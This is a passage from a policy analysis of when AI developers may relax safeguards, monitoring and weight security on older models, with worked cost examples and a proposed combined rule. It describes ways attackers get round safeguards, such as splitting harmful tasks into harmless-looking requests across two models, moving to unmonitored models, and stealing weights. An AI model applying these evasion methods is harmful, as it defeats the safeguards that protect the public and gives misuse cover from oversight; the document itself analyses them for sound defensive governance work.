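The "alone" figures are the better of two attempts by a single model, one with the whole task at once and one with the task split up. In a second experiment, on 130 hacking scripts, Mixtral's success rate rose from 11% alone to 22% with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 graded both experiments and another AI model wrote the tasks, so the exact rates are less reliable than the finding that success rates increased greatly. Both experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and today's models could behave differently.

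Every row used the same Claude 3 Opus, but how much it helped attackers depended heavily on the model it was paired with. A new open-weight model can therefore immediately make an old closed model more useful to attackers. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should keep reassessing a model for as long as they offer it.

The effect probably fades eventually. Mixtral could do a quarter of the tasks alone and gained only six points from Claude's help. An open-weight model that matches the old one in some domain would gain little from it there, unless the two fail on different steps. Combinations may be riskiest earlier, when open-weight models are good enough to build on the old model's work but can't yet replace it.

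### New roles and late discoveries

An old model can also gain users or be put to a new use. Opus 4.8, for example, became the fallback for requests that Fable 5's filters block, so its safeguards matter most for the requests that Anthropic considers most sensitive. In Franco's tests, Opus 4.8 was noticeably weaker than either Fable model on requests about ransomware and exploits. ChatGPT had a similar arrangement in 2025. According to NBC News, it switched free users from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini after ten messages in five hours, so they could easily end up on the model that was more vulnerable to the bypass.

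More use also exposes rare faults that testing missed. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations. A developer that runs 10,000 test conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing one. In a million real conversations a day, the model would give about ten.

GPT-5 may be an example. According to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI employees kept finding problematic answers after the model's release in summer 2025. Some users received step-by-step guides that employees said a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts involved but lowered the model's risk rating that autumn.

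### When to test again

Most of these changes happen at a recognisable moment, so a developer can decide in advance which events call for a new test.

| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| A new tool or much better scaffold | The model's dangerous abilities when it has the tool |
| A stronger open-weight model | Harmful tasks split between the two models |
| A newly published bypass | The safeguards of every model still on offer |
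| A jump in use, or a new role | Safeguards against the kinds of request the model now gets |
| A serious incident | The fault involved, in related models too |
| Six months with none of these | The abilities that were closest to a threshold |

Existing rules cover only part of this list. Anthropic assesses all its public models every three to six months. Between those reports, its policy requires an extra analysis only when the company releases a significantly more capable model or internally uses a model that poses significantly greater risks. Neither condition would be met if a new tool made an old model much better at hacking. The EU's code of practice takes a broader approach, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. It calls for lighter tests at suitable trigger points and full assessments before a model's release and before updates to its safety report.

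To keep a re-test small, the developer could rerun only the few tests on which the model came closest to a threshold, with the safeguards off, the best current scaffold and a generous token limit. If the score barely changes as the token limit rises, the developer can probably wait longer before the next test. The developer also needs to record which version it tested, because a model can change while keeping its name. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it noted that its comparison figures for older models such as o3 came from the latest versions of those models and might differ slightly from the figures published at launch.

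Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means strengthening safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. AISI's experience gives a rough idea of how large the buffer should be. If two weeks of work on a scaffold can add almost 10 points to a cyber score, a five-point buffer is too small.

### What monitoring adds and what it costs

Monitoring is the easiest safeguard to justify keeping on an old model. It blocks few honest users, since most never notice it, and it has uncovered most of the known misuse cases. It can also catch some attackers that refusals miss. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the frontier model received only harmless-looking requests, so it had nothing to refuse. A monitoring system that compares requests over time might detect the pattern, although many such requests will look like ordinary work.

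Developers can share much of the cost of monitoring between models by using the same classifiers, investigators and lists of banned accounts for all of them. Sharing also makes the monitoring work better. An attacker refused by the newest model may turn to an older one, and an investigator who sees only the activity on the newest model would think the attacker had given up.

The main drawbacks are the loss of user privacy and the staff time required. The privacy loss is harder to reduce because this kind of monitoring depends on stored records. Customers with the strictest privacy rules, such as banks and hospitals, may also be slow to change models, so they could make up a growing share of an old model's users. Letting these customers store their own records, as Anthropic does, seems better than exempting the old model from monitoring.

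Staff time is easier to save. In a made-up example, an old model's classifiers flag 2,000 sessions a month, 100 of them as serious, and a person needs five minutes to review each session.

| Review policy | Hours per month |
|---|---|
| Review every flag | 167 |
| Review all serious flags and a random 10% of the rest | 24 |
| Review only serious flags | 8 |

The middle policy saves about 85% of the work. A reviewer has an 88% chance of seeing at least one flag from someone who triggers 20 minor flags, but only a 10% chance if that person triggers just one. The sample also lets the developer check whether the classifier is wrongly marking serious cases as minor, which it couldn't do if it reviewed only serious flags. Human review of minor flags is therefore a sensible first thing to cut. Automated scanning and review of serious flags should be among the last things cut, especially in biology,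 where a single missed case could matter a great deal.

Attackers can avoid all this by moving to a model that nobody monitors. As they leave, monitoring the old model catches fewer people, but it also takes less work and computing because reviewers have fewer flags to read and classifiers have less traffic to scan. If the developer stopped monitoring, attackers would have another unmonitored model to use, and the developer would lose its best way to notice them coming back. It therefore makes sense to keep some monitoring for as long as the developer offers the model, and to reduce human review as serious flags become rarer.

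### Withdrawing a model instead

A developer that no longer wants to pay for an old model's safeguards can stop offering the model. This ends misuse and accidents through the developer's service and stops attackers from combining the model with newer ones. Relaxing the safeguards also saves money, but it leaves the model available to everyone.

Withdrawing a model helps most when its users move to a better-protected one. Against the bypass NBC News tried, moving everyone from o4-mini to GPT-5 would have been a big improvement, while moving them to GPT-5-mini would have helped much less. The bypass failed in all 20 attempts on GPT-5, although its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. Some people with harmful aims will move to the same replacements as other users. For instance, the bird flu researcher described earlier switched to another small Claude model when Anthropic withdrew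 Sonnet 4.

Honest users can lose a lot when a model is withdrawn. A company may have spent months adjusting its software to the model's habits, and a replacement can cost more or fail in unfamiliar ways. Once the model is gone, scientists can't exactly repeat experiments that used it. Others just like the old model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

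Advance notice makes the change easier for customers, and Anthropic gives them at least 60 days before it retires a public model. A developer could also restrict access in stages, first closing the old model to new customers and later limiting it to those who have shown they need it. That would keep most of the benefit for existing users while making the model harder for attackers to reach, although they could still get access by stealing a customer's account.

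If a developer can't keep an old model's filters up to date, withdrawing the model is safer than leaving it available with protections that attackers already know how to bypass. Developers can't withdraw open-weight models this way, and a closed model can still be stolen after withdrawal if the developer keeps its weights. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists.

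## Should the weights of an older model still be guarded?

If a developer withdraws a model but keeps its weights, someone could still steal them, and the risk adds up over the years. If the chance of theft is 1% a year, the chance over twenty years is about 18%. How much this risk matters depends on what the thief would gain beyond what they could download elsewhere.

### What a thief gains

The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for a study of how to protect frontier model weights. According to RAND, someone who has stolen the weights needs only two more things to use the model without restrictions or monitoring. One is computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens for models of that time. The other is the model's architecture, or how its parts fit together, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights.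 The thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

Stolen weights lose most of their value once a better open-weight model exists. Attackers can download that model for free, strip out its refusals and run it without monitoring. A company that wants a base for further training can also start from it. But this holds only for tasks at which the open-weight model is better, so the old weights may still be worth stealing if the older model is stronger at, for example, virology.

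A thief may also learn about the developer's methods, because the weights reveal much of the architecture and let a rival study how the developer trained the model to behave. This knowledge loses value as other developers work out the same methods, and guarding the weights never fully protected it. RAND points out that the architecture is much easier to steal than the weights, because it is a small amount of information that many engineers need to know.

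The old weights may also help an attacker against the developer's newer models, even if a rival has released an open-weight model. Developers sometimes make a new model by training an old one further. In that case, someone who steals the old model already has much of the new one and might only need to imitate the later training. They can also test safeguard bypasses on the stolen copy unnoticed, then try the successful ones on its successor. Before relaxing security on an old model, a developer should check which of its current models descend from it.

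### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their skill and resources, and defines a security level for each class.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised crime groups and dishonest insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority for them |

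RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. Eight of them are probably feasible only for the top two classes of attacker, so a developer needs extra defences to reach security level 4 or 5. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers had roughly finished level 2 and were working towards level 3. If that is right, a determined state could probably steal most models already, and relaxing security on an old one would mainly make theft easier for criminals and insiders.

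For developers that do reach the higher levels, the most expensive measures are the best ones to relax first. A state agency that can defeat level 3 has little reason to go after an old model instead of the newest one. Background checks and limits on who can open the files cost much less, and they stop people who would take whatever they could reach.

### The European exemption

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) already makes weight security depend on what open-weight models can do. Under Commitment 6, signatories must protect their models against theft and unauthorised release. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. The commitment is part of the code's safety and security chapter, which the European Commission says applies only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

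The exemption applies only if the older model is inferior to an open-weight model. Equal capability isn't enough, and a closed model doesn't count, however poorly its owner secures it. The exemption also covers only security. Williams and colleagues read the code as allowing a comparison with open-weight models for weight security, but find it less clear whether a developer may use a competitor's model to justify weaker filters or monitoring.

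Commitment 6 doesn't specify whether "capabilities" means general ability or ability in each risk domain. On the first reading, a developer could stop guarding a model with unmatched skill in virology because a downloadable model had overtaken it at most other things. The second reading better fits the commitment's purpose, which is to keep the risks from theft acceptable.

If no exemption applies, the duty lasts until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights, even if it takes the model off the market before then. A signatory that promises to keep its old weights indefinitely, as Anthropic has, must therefore keep guarding each old model until a downloadable one surpasses it.

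Small changes in wording can greatly alter such a rule. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, applies the security duty to models whose capabilities are "not inferior to those of at least one open ...". Taken literally, this covers almost every model, because some open-weight models are very weak. METR presumably meant models that no open-weight model has surpassed.

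### Google DeepMind's clause

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026, still the newest listed in late July) recommends a security level for each capability threshold. For models that could greatly help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 for one that could replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities at about the same cost.

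Google DeepMind may adjust the security levels it recommends if a model's capabilities aren't "meaningfully different" from those of other publicly available models with weaker security. It reasons that stronger security would then bring little benefit. Its misuse thresholds stay the same, because it measures them against a world without generative AI. An old model can therefore stay above a threshold while the security recommended for it falls.

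Google DeepMind's clause is looser than the European exemption because the other model only has to match the older one and apparently doesn't have to be downloadable. In the invented history of model A, a rival's closed model matched A in June. If the rival guarded its weights poorly, the clause could apply to A that month. An open-weight model matched A in October, but the European exemption would apply only once an open-weight model surpassed A.

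I find the European condition more convincing. Weak security at a rival makes theft more likely, but until someone steals the rival's weights, attackers can't run that model or A privately. Relaxing security on A would give them a second model to try to steal. Once an open-weight model has surpassed A, attackers can download that model instead of stealing one.

Google DeepMind also considers a model's security adequate if, for example, it is at least as strong as what others apply to models with similar capabilities or risks. Williams and colleagues note that the September 2025 revision dropped the line tying adoption of the protocols to other organisations' conduct. The revision kept the clause on weaker security elsewhere, and the current version still includes it.

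### What relaxing would save

Relaxing security on one old model often saves little, because developers protect many models with the same staff and systems. Google DeepMind relies on Google's shared security infrastructure and expects its protection to exceed the recommended levels in many cases, so lowering the recommendation for a single model might not change how that model is protected.

To take invented figures, suppose a developer spends $50 million a year on weight security. If 90% of that pays for shared guards, software and investigators, and the rest is divided equally among five models, no longer guarding one model saves $1 million a year. If losing the newest model's weights would cost $1 billion, relaxing security on the old model would cancel that saving if it raised the yearly chance of that loss by just 0.1 percentage points.

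That risk can arise in several ways. RAND's list of attack methods includes finding less secure copies of sensitive data and using less secure ways to log in. An attacker who breaks into the old model's servers might find passwords that also work elsewhere, or learn how the company's software loads and runs its models. If the old and new weights are on the same machines, letting more employees open the old weights may make it easier for them to reach the new ones.

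The savings are larger where security slows research. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that security teams at AI companies want stronger protection but try not to slow down development. Google DeepMind considers security levels above 2+ probably unwarranted for cyber capabilities, partly because defenders can adapt and partly because of the "costs to innovation". RAND thinks most people who use a model's weights don't need to copy them, so a restricted interface would be enough. But scientists who study a model's internals may need fuller access, and an old model could be a good one to give them.

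Strict security also limits where a model can run. A developer that keeps a model's weights in a few highly protected data centres can't install the model on a hospital's own servers, or in a country that has no suitable data centre. Letting an old model run in those places could be very valuable to customers whose data can't leave their premises.

The developer could get these benefits without endangering newer models by moving the old weights to separate machines, with separate accounts and no connection to the main systems. This separation also costs money, so it makes sense only if researchers or customers will use the extra freedom.

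The developer should also expect that a lightly guarded model may become public. If the chance of a leak is 5% a year, it is 23% over five years, and nobody can retrieve the file once copies are circulating. RAND cites a Meta language model that leaked in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in 2024, and ranks at least one of them among the best of its day. Before removing most of the protection, a developer should therefore ask whether it could accept everyone having the weights.

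### Publishing an older model

Publishing the weights is the furthest a developer can go in relaxing safeguards. It ends weight security, because guarding a file that anyone can download serves no purpose. It also means the developer can never again filter or monitor what people do with their own copies of the model.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made a practice of publishing earlier models, though not always on time. Musk promised on March 11, 2024 to release Grok-1, and The Verge's *xAI open sources Grok* reported the release within a week. Grok-1 still powered the company's chatbot then, so it was hardly an old model. Grok 2.5 followed in August 2025. Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, quotes xAI's description of it as the company's "best model last year".

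Musk said at the time that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, which meant February 2026. That month he again confirmed that xAI would release it, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). The weights had apparently still not appeared by July, though the evidence for this is thin because it comes from *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion.

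Musk's promise set a date but no condition on Grok 3's capabilities. By February 2026 the model was a year old, and the measured lags suggest that open-weight models had probably caught up with its general ability. Its age alone didn't show whether they had also caught up in biology.

Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* reported complaints about the 2025 release's licence, which restricts commercial products built on the model, and about earlier versions of Grok, which had produced hateful and conspiratorial answers that xAI had to fix. A licence restrains honest companies much more than criminals, so its restrictions probably reduce the benefits of releasing the weights more than they reduce misuse. If someone finds a similar fault in Grok 2.5, xAI can correct its own service but not the downloaded copies.

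The benefits of publishing an old model's weights may also be modest. Publishing is safest when better open-weight models exist, and by then few people need the old one. The main exceptions are scientists and customers whose work depends on that model. xAI's download page for the model at one point listed 7,813 downloads in the previous month and no outside company hosting it.

### Thinking Machines' two questions

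The American AI company Thinking Machines Lab proposed a more careful approach in July 2026, after publishing the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) covers both the model's safety and the world's readiness for it. To assess safety, developers test which harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people can use it for them, and what happens without its guardrails. Readiness depends on several layers of defence, such as organisations that patch their systems early and researchers who build tools to catch attacks.

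The company would widen access in stages, which could include a monitored service, further training on the developer's own servers, and access for vetted defenders. At each stage it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. It adds that a model may become less risky as its surroundings change, so a developer could reasonably publish one it had once kept closed.

Neither Inkling model was among the most capable at the frontier, so the company mainly asked whether their release would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It tested them in three ways:

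- Its own staff tested knowledge and practical ability in weapons and hacking, other kinds of misuse, and responses to text, images and audio in 17 languages. The results were in line with those of other open-weight models.
- Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI, for example, looked for dangerous help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.
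- A fine-tuning study tried to draw out the worst the models could do.

Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. It considered matching other models' test results insufficient evidence, so it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. A developer that wants to publish an old closed model should check for the same kind of difference. But the baseline changes as other models are released, so the comparison can't establish that the total risk from open-weight models is acceptable. Inkling is also a weak test of whether society is ready for a model's release, because a society that isn't ready for Inkling is already exposed to similar models.

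The company argues that openness lets people adapt a model to their own work, examine and revise the choices its makers built into it, and develop expertise that might otherwise stay in a few laboratories. Releasing only the weights provides some of these benefits. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry, xAI released the finished model without its training data or the base model from an earlier stage of training, so outsiders can study how Grok behaves but can't fully trace why.

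The main objection to releasing an older model's weights is that attackers can use them as freely as defenders can. Thinking Machines accepts that it is unclear whether open weights help defenders or attackers more, since people can use the same skill to repair software or attack unpatched systems. METR's stricter template would bar publication of any model that gives non-experts significant help with biological or chemical weapons, with no exception for models that others have overtaken.

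A developer could provide some of the benefits of publishing an old model's weights without releasing them. It could let outside scientists and customers run the model and train it further on the company's servers, so that scientists could do research and customers could adapt the model. If a scientist found a dangerous ability that the original tests had missed, the developer could still close the service.

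## What would a defensible schedule for relaxing safeguards look like?

A developer that relaxes safeguards in steps can stop when something goes wrong, provided it has decided beforehand what counts as going wrong. Two precedents suggest this is difficult. OpenAI released a language model in four stages in 2019, and the US government repeatedly loosened its export controls on fast computers as the technology spread.

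### GPT-2 in four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a text in fairly convincing prose. It published the weights of only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the full model. The company hoped few would do so at first, giving the field time to discuss the consequences.

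In May OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters. It thought this version was riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full model, and believed many others could already train something similar. This was an early use of the marginal-risk argument. OpenAI also considered how easy each size was to use and the demand for legitimate uses, but it didn't say what level any of these factors had to reach before a release.

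The version of GPT-2 released in August had 774 million parameters. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, which was a reason to release it, but its other findings favored waiting. In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. OpenAI also thought a usable detector of machine-written text would probably have to be at least 99.9% accurate, and existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s.

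Two master's students at Brown University then published the weights of their own version of the full model. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and noted that the students had never worked on language models. A student in Munich had also built a copy, and *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* announced that the copy would go online on July 1 unless someone offered a convincing reason against it. After talking to other researchers, the student decided not to publish it.

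OpenAI released the full model in November. Readers had rated its text only slightly more credible than the August version's (6.91 out of 10 against 6.72), and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its original plan so that others could learn from a complete staged release. It released the model even though its detector caught about 95% of the model's text, a rate OpenAI considered too unreliable to use alone and still well short of the accuracy it had described in August.

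The delay in releasing GPT-2 gave outside partners nine months for research, but we can't tell whether it prevented any harm. The model was hard to use for large-scale deception without a person checking its output, and the people who discussed misusing it on public forums showed little technical skill. By May 2024, the smallest version took an hour and a half to train from scratch on a rented server (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

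OpenAI was also largely unable to learn how far other groups' replications had got, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). A schedule that depends on comparable models is much easier to follow if it counts only models that anyone can download and test.

### Foreign availability and the speed of computers

US export law has an explicit test for lifting a control because buyers can get the same thing elsewhere. Under BIS's *Part 768*, a regulation of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, an item has "foreign availability" if it meets four criteria:

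- The country concerned can in fact obtain it.
- It comes from a source outside the United States.
- There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.
- It is of comparable quality, which covers function, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control.

Any company may submit evidence that an item meets the criteria. Once the bureau accepts the case, the Secretary of Commerce has four months to decide. If the Secretary finds that the item meets the criteria, the government lifts the national security control unless the President keeps it. A President who keeps it must negotiate with the supplying countries to end the foreign supply.

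Parts of this test would suit AI models well. For friendlier countries, an item ordinarily doesn't count as available if allied governments also require a licence for it. Similarly, a rival's well-guarded closed model shouldn't count as an alternative for attackers. The rule also prevents officials from approving so many licences on grounds of availability that the approvals themselves defeat the control.

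The government's record with fast computers is less encouraging. It measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) until 2006, when it switched to a unit called the weighted teraflop. These are some of the limits above which exports to countries such as China and Russia needed a licence:

| Date | Limit |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
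| March 2000 | 6,500 MTOPS for military users, 20,000 for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for everyone |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS, up from 85,000 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops |
| September 2017 | 16 weighted teraflops, up from 12.5 |

The last increase comes from WorldECR (2017), a trade journal. Between 1993 and 2002 alone, the limit rose nearly a thousandfold.

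Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), criticised these changes for years. GAO (1998) reported that after the 1996 increase, computers went to China and Russia without licences, including 17 that exporters sent illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that engineers could link ordinary, uncontrolled computers into clusters that reached 70,000 MTOPS. The limit for a single machine was 28,000, so it no longer kept that much computing power from anyone who could build a cluster. But a Defense Department analysis the next year concluded that clusters weren't really comparable to a single fast machine. Two systems with the same speed rating could differ in usefulness, as two AI models with the same benchmark score can.

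To justify the 2002 increase, the government told Congress that computers near the new limit would be widely available by early that year, and it named ten companies. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of them was making such a machine in May. The prediction came from the computer industry, which wanted the limit raised. Commerce hadn't carried out a foreign availability assessment because, officials said, industry had made its case informally.

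In 2006 the US government justified a new export limit for high-performance computers partly by using a public ranking of supercomputers whose owners report their own results. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers only under extensive conditions, and that under the new limit all but one could go to China, India or Russia with no licence or conditions. The Defense Department replied that computers last three to six years and that many of the exported ones were already becoming obsolete. GAO answered that a machine the US government no longer finds useful may still have military value to another country. Likewise, an AI model that its developer has replaced may still have military value to another country.

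China has proposed a simpler exception. Its draft export controls of October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies but exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The exemption would not cover an unpublished model that performs as well as a published one.

### Four simple rules

A developer could relax each safeguard a **fixed time** after release. This rule depends only on the date, and customers can plan around it. But a developer could game it by counting from a preview for a few partners, or by retraining an old model and keeping its name. The rule would also relax safeguards too early if other developers took longer than expected to catch up, as a four-month rule would have done with some of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber restrictions. The right number of months is also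 unclear. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found no standard interval between release stages and noted that serious research on a system's effects can take weeks to years.

Another rule is to relax a safeguard when a **comparable open-weight model** exists. To apply it, the developer needs test results for both models, without guardrails, in each risk domain. The developer could game the rule by choosing a public benchmark on which the open-weight model does unusually well, by accepting a forecast instead of test results, as Commerce did, or by publishing a comparable model itself. Even an honest comparison doesn't justify relaxing the safeguard if attackers haven't heard of the open-weight model or can't run it. The rule also lets total risk rise, because it doesn't limit how dangerous the two models may be.

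If the developer instead waits for **measured defences**, it can relax a safeguard once potential victims are harder to hurt, whether or not anyone has matched the model. It needs data held mostly by other organisations, such as how many computers have received a software update. A developer in a hurry could choose a flattering measure, such as the number of flaws found instead of the number fixed. An average can also look good while hospitals and factories remain exposed. In biology, defences may take so long to build that the rule makes the safeguards permanent in practice.

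A rule of **never relaxing** safeguards needs no evidence, but it gives a developer a motive to avoid strong safeguards from the start, perhaps by judging a borderline model to be just below the capability threshold. The developer could also escape the rule by withdrawing the old model and selling a nearly identical one under a new name. As more attackers gain access to an alternative, the safeguards stop fewer of them but still burden every honest user. The rule is reasonable for some safeguards, such as withholding the weights of a model that could help a novice start an epidemic, but it is a poor one for a filter that blocks programmers from checking their own code.

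### A combined rule

Each of these rules leaves out something that another one covers, so a better rule combines them. For each risk domain, a developer may lift a safeguard against misuse only if all of these conditions hold:

- **Match.** An open-weight model from another developer scores at least as high as the older model on every test of dangerous ability in that domain, including at least one private test. The testers remove the refusals from both models and give them the same up-to-date tools.
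- **Reach.** The kind of attacker that the safeguard targets can run the open-weight model in practice. Testers can check this by giving someone with that attacker's skills and budget a week to get it working.
- **Defences.** A measure of defence has reached a level that the developer published when it released the older model.
- **Benefit.** The yearly benefit to honest users exceeds the expected yearly harm from the change. The developer gets the harm by multiplying the extra successful attacks, estimated with the earlier formula for marginal risk, by the damage each one does. It uses the pessimistic end of each estimate and includes any gain to attackers from combining the two models.

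The Match condition excludes the developer's own open-weight models because otherwise the developer could create the alternative that justifies relaxing its own rules. The export test excludes American suppliers for the same reason. The level for the Defences condition needs to be set at release because OpenAI's experience with GPT-2 suggests that a developer can easily lower its expectations later.

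The rule also has three procedural requirements. The developer must test the conditions twice, three months apart for cyber and six months apart for biology, and find that they hold both times. Repeating the tests guards against a lucky result, and the wait gives defenders a little more time. An outside organisation must repeat the tests for Match and Reach, check the evidence for Defences and Benefit, and publish its conclusion. The developer must also announce in advance what would make it restore the safeguard, such as a doubling of serious misuse attempts or a new tool that makes the older model much more capable than the open-weight one. It should keep the old filter ready to switch back on within a day.

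None of this applies to loss of control or accidents, and the developer keeps its automated monitoring for as long as it offers the model.

Some steps are much easier to undo than others, so they shouldn't all have to meet the same conditions.

| Step | Conditions | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Give vetted users looser access | Benefit, counting harm from stolen or misused accounts | Close the accounts |
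| Lift a filter for everyone in one domain | All four in that domain | Switch the filter on again |
| Reduce weight security substantially | All four in every misuse domain, assuming that the weights leak | Restore it, if nobody has copied the weights yet |
| Publish the weights | All four in every misuse domain, counting harm in all later years | Impossible |

A developer can start by giving vetted users access to restricted help, because the public still can't get it. Relaxing weight security comes late in the schedule because a leak has nearly the same result as publication. Stability AI planned to offer its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

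Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, but developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

### One model over 24 months

Suppose a developer releases a closed model, M, with full safeguards in month 0. The lags in this example come from published estimates, and everything else is made up.

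For cyber, it assumes that an open-weight model matches M after seven months, the upper end of the estimates by AISI and Epoch AI. The filter mainly targets criminal groups that can rent servers, so the Reach condition holds a month later. Defences reach their published level in month 12.

Biology has no published lag, so the example uses a guess of ten months, the longest lag found on private tests of general ability. The biology filter mainly targets lone novices, so Reach can't be met until a matching model runs on a home computer. Going by Epoch AI's estimate for general ability, that takes about a year. DNA suppliers don't reach the stated level of screening within the example's 24 months.

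Benefit needs more assumptions:

| | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers per year | 1,000 | 10 |
| Increase in each one's chance of success with M's help | 0.4 percentage points | 0.01 percentage points |
| Damage from one success | $2 million | $1 trillion |
| Expected yearly harm if nobody has an alternative | $8 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly benefit of lifting the filter for everyone | $3 million | $5 million |
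| Time for the share without an alternative to halve | 3 months | 6 months |

The 0.4-point cyber increase applies once defences have improved, and the halving starts when Reach holds. The example leaves out any gain from combining models.

In month 12, the expected harm from lifting the cyber filter is $3.2 million a year, slightly more than the benefit. The expected harm falls to $2.5 million in month 13, and all four conditions hold for the first time. They still hold after the three-month wait, so the developer lifts the filter in month 16.

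In biology, the share of attackers without an alternative has halved twice by month 24, but lifting the filter would still cause an expected $250 million of harm a year, against a benefit of $5 million. Better DNA screening would reduce that harm, but it would have to cut it by a factor of 50 before lifting the filter made sense.

| Month | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full safeguards | Full safeguards |
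| 3 | Vetted defenders get looser access | Vetted researchers get looser access |
| 7 | Match holds | |
| 8 | Reach holds | |
| 10 | | Match holds |
| 12 | Defences holds | Reach holds |
| 13 | Benefit holds, and the waiting period starts | |
| 16 | The developer lifts the filter and keeps monitoring | |
| 24 | The filter is still off | The filter is still on |

Vetted access can start in month 3 because it gives attackers much less access. Suppose looser access is worth $15 million a year to vetted biologists and 1% of would-be attackers could get in through one of their accounts. The expected harm is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million. Vetted access passes, but not by much, so the quality of the identity checks matters a great deal. In cyber, it passes easily, even before defences have improved.

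The developer can't publish M's weights within the 24 months because, although M qualifies in cyber, anyone who downloaded it would also get its biology capabilities. The developer must also keep most of the security around M's weights, however old M seems by then.

The cyber date moves by several months if the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Developer lifts the cyber filter | Biology filter in month 24 |
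|---|---|---|
| As above | Month 16 | On |
| Open-weight models take twice as long | Month 23 | On |
| Each successful attack does ten times the damage | Month 26 | On |

Doubling the cyber lag delays the match, and therefore the final date, by seven months. Making each attack ten times worse delays the final date by ten months, because the share of attackers without an alternative halves every three months and so takes ten months to fall tenfold.

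That delay is right only if the share keeps falling, which is doubtful. If 5% of attackers never find or bother with the open-weight model, lifting the filter in the original example always adds at least $0.4 million a year in expected harm, still well below the benefit. If attacks are ten times as damaging, the harm never falls below $4 million, which exceeds the benefit, so the developer should never lift the filter. A developer needs to know whether some attackers will keep using its service even when they could use an open-weight model, and its record of blocked attempts is the best evidence.

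If the damage were ten times larger, the early steps for biology would also change. Vetted access would then add $100 million in expected harm, far more than its benefit. The developer would have to either wait or improve its checks until fewer than 0.15% of attackers could get through.

These dates depend on uncertain inputs, and nobody can measure the chance of a biological attack to within a factor of ten. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing which mistakes matter than for setting exact dates. In cyber, a moderate error moves the date by a few months, and the developer can reverse the step. In biology, the estimated harm in month 24 exceeds the benefit by so much that the filter should stay even if that estimate is ten times too high.

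### Objections

*A rule that depends on other developers' models rewards the least careful of them.* One reckless open-weight release could satisfy Match for every closed developer. The combined rule limits the damage. The release affects only older models that it really equals, so newer models keep their safeguards. Closed rivals with weak filters don't count. Defences must also have reached the published level, and a rival's release does not improve them.

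But this is only a partial answer, because a reckless release still raises the total risk and may lead closed developers to relax sooner. The export rules suggest a further remedy, since they require a President who keeps a control despite foreign availability to try to end the foreign supply. Regulators could similarly require a developer that claims a match to tell them which open-weight model it means and what that model can do. They couldn't recall the model, but they could act before its developer released the next one.

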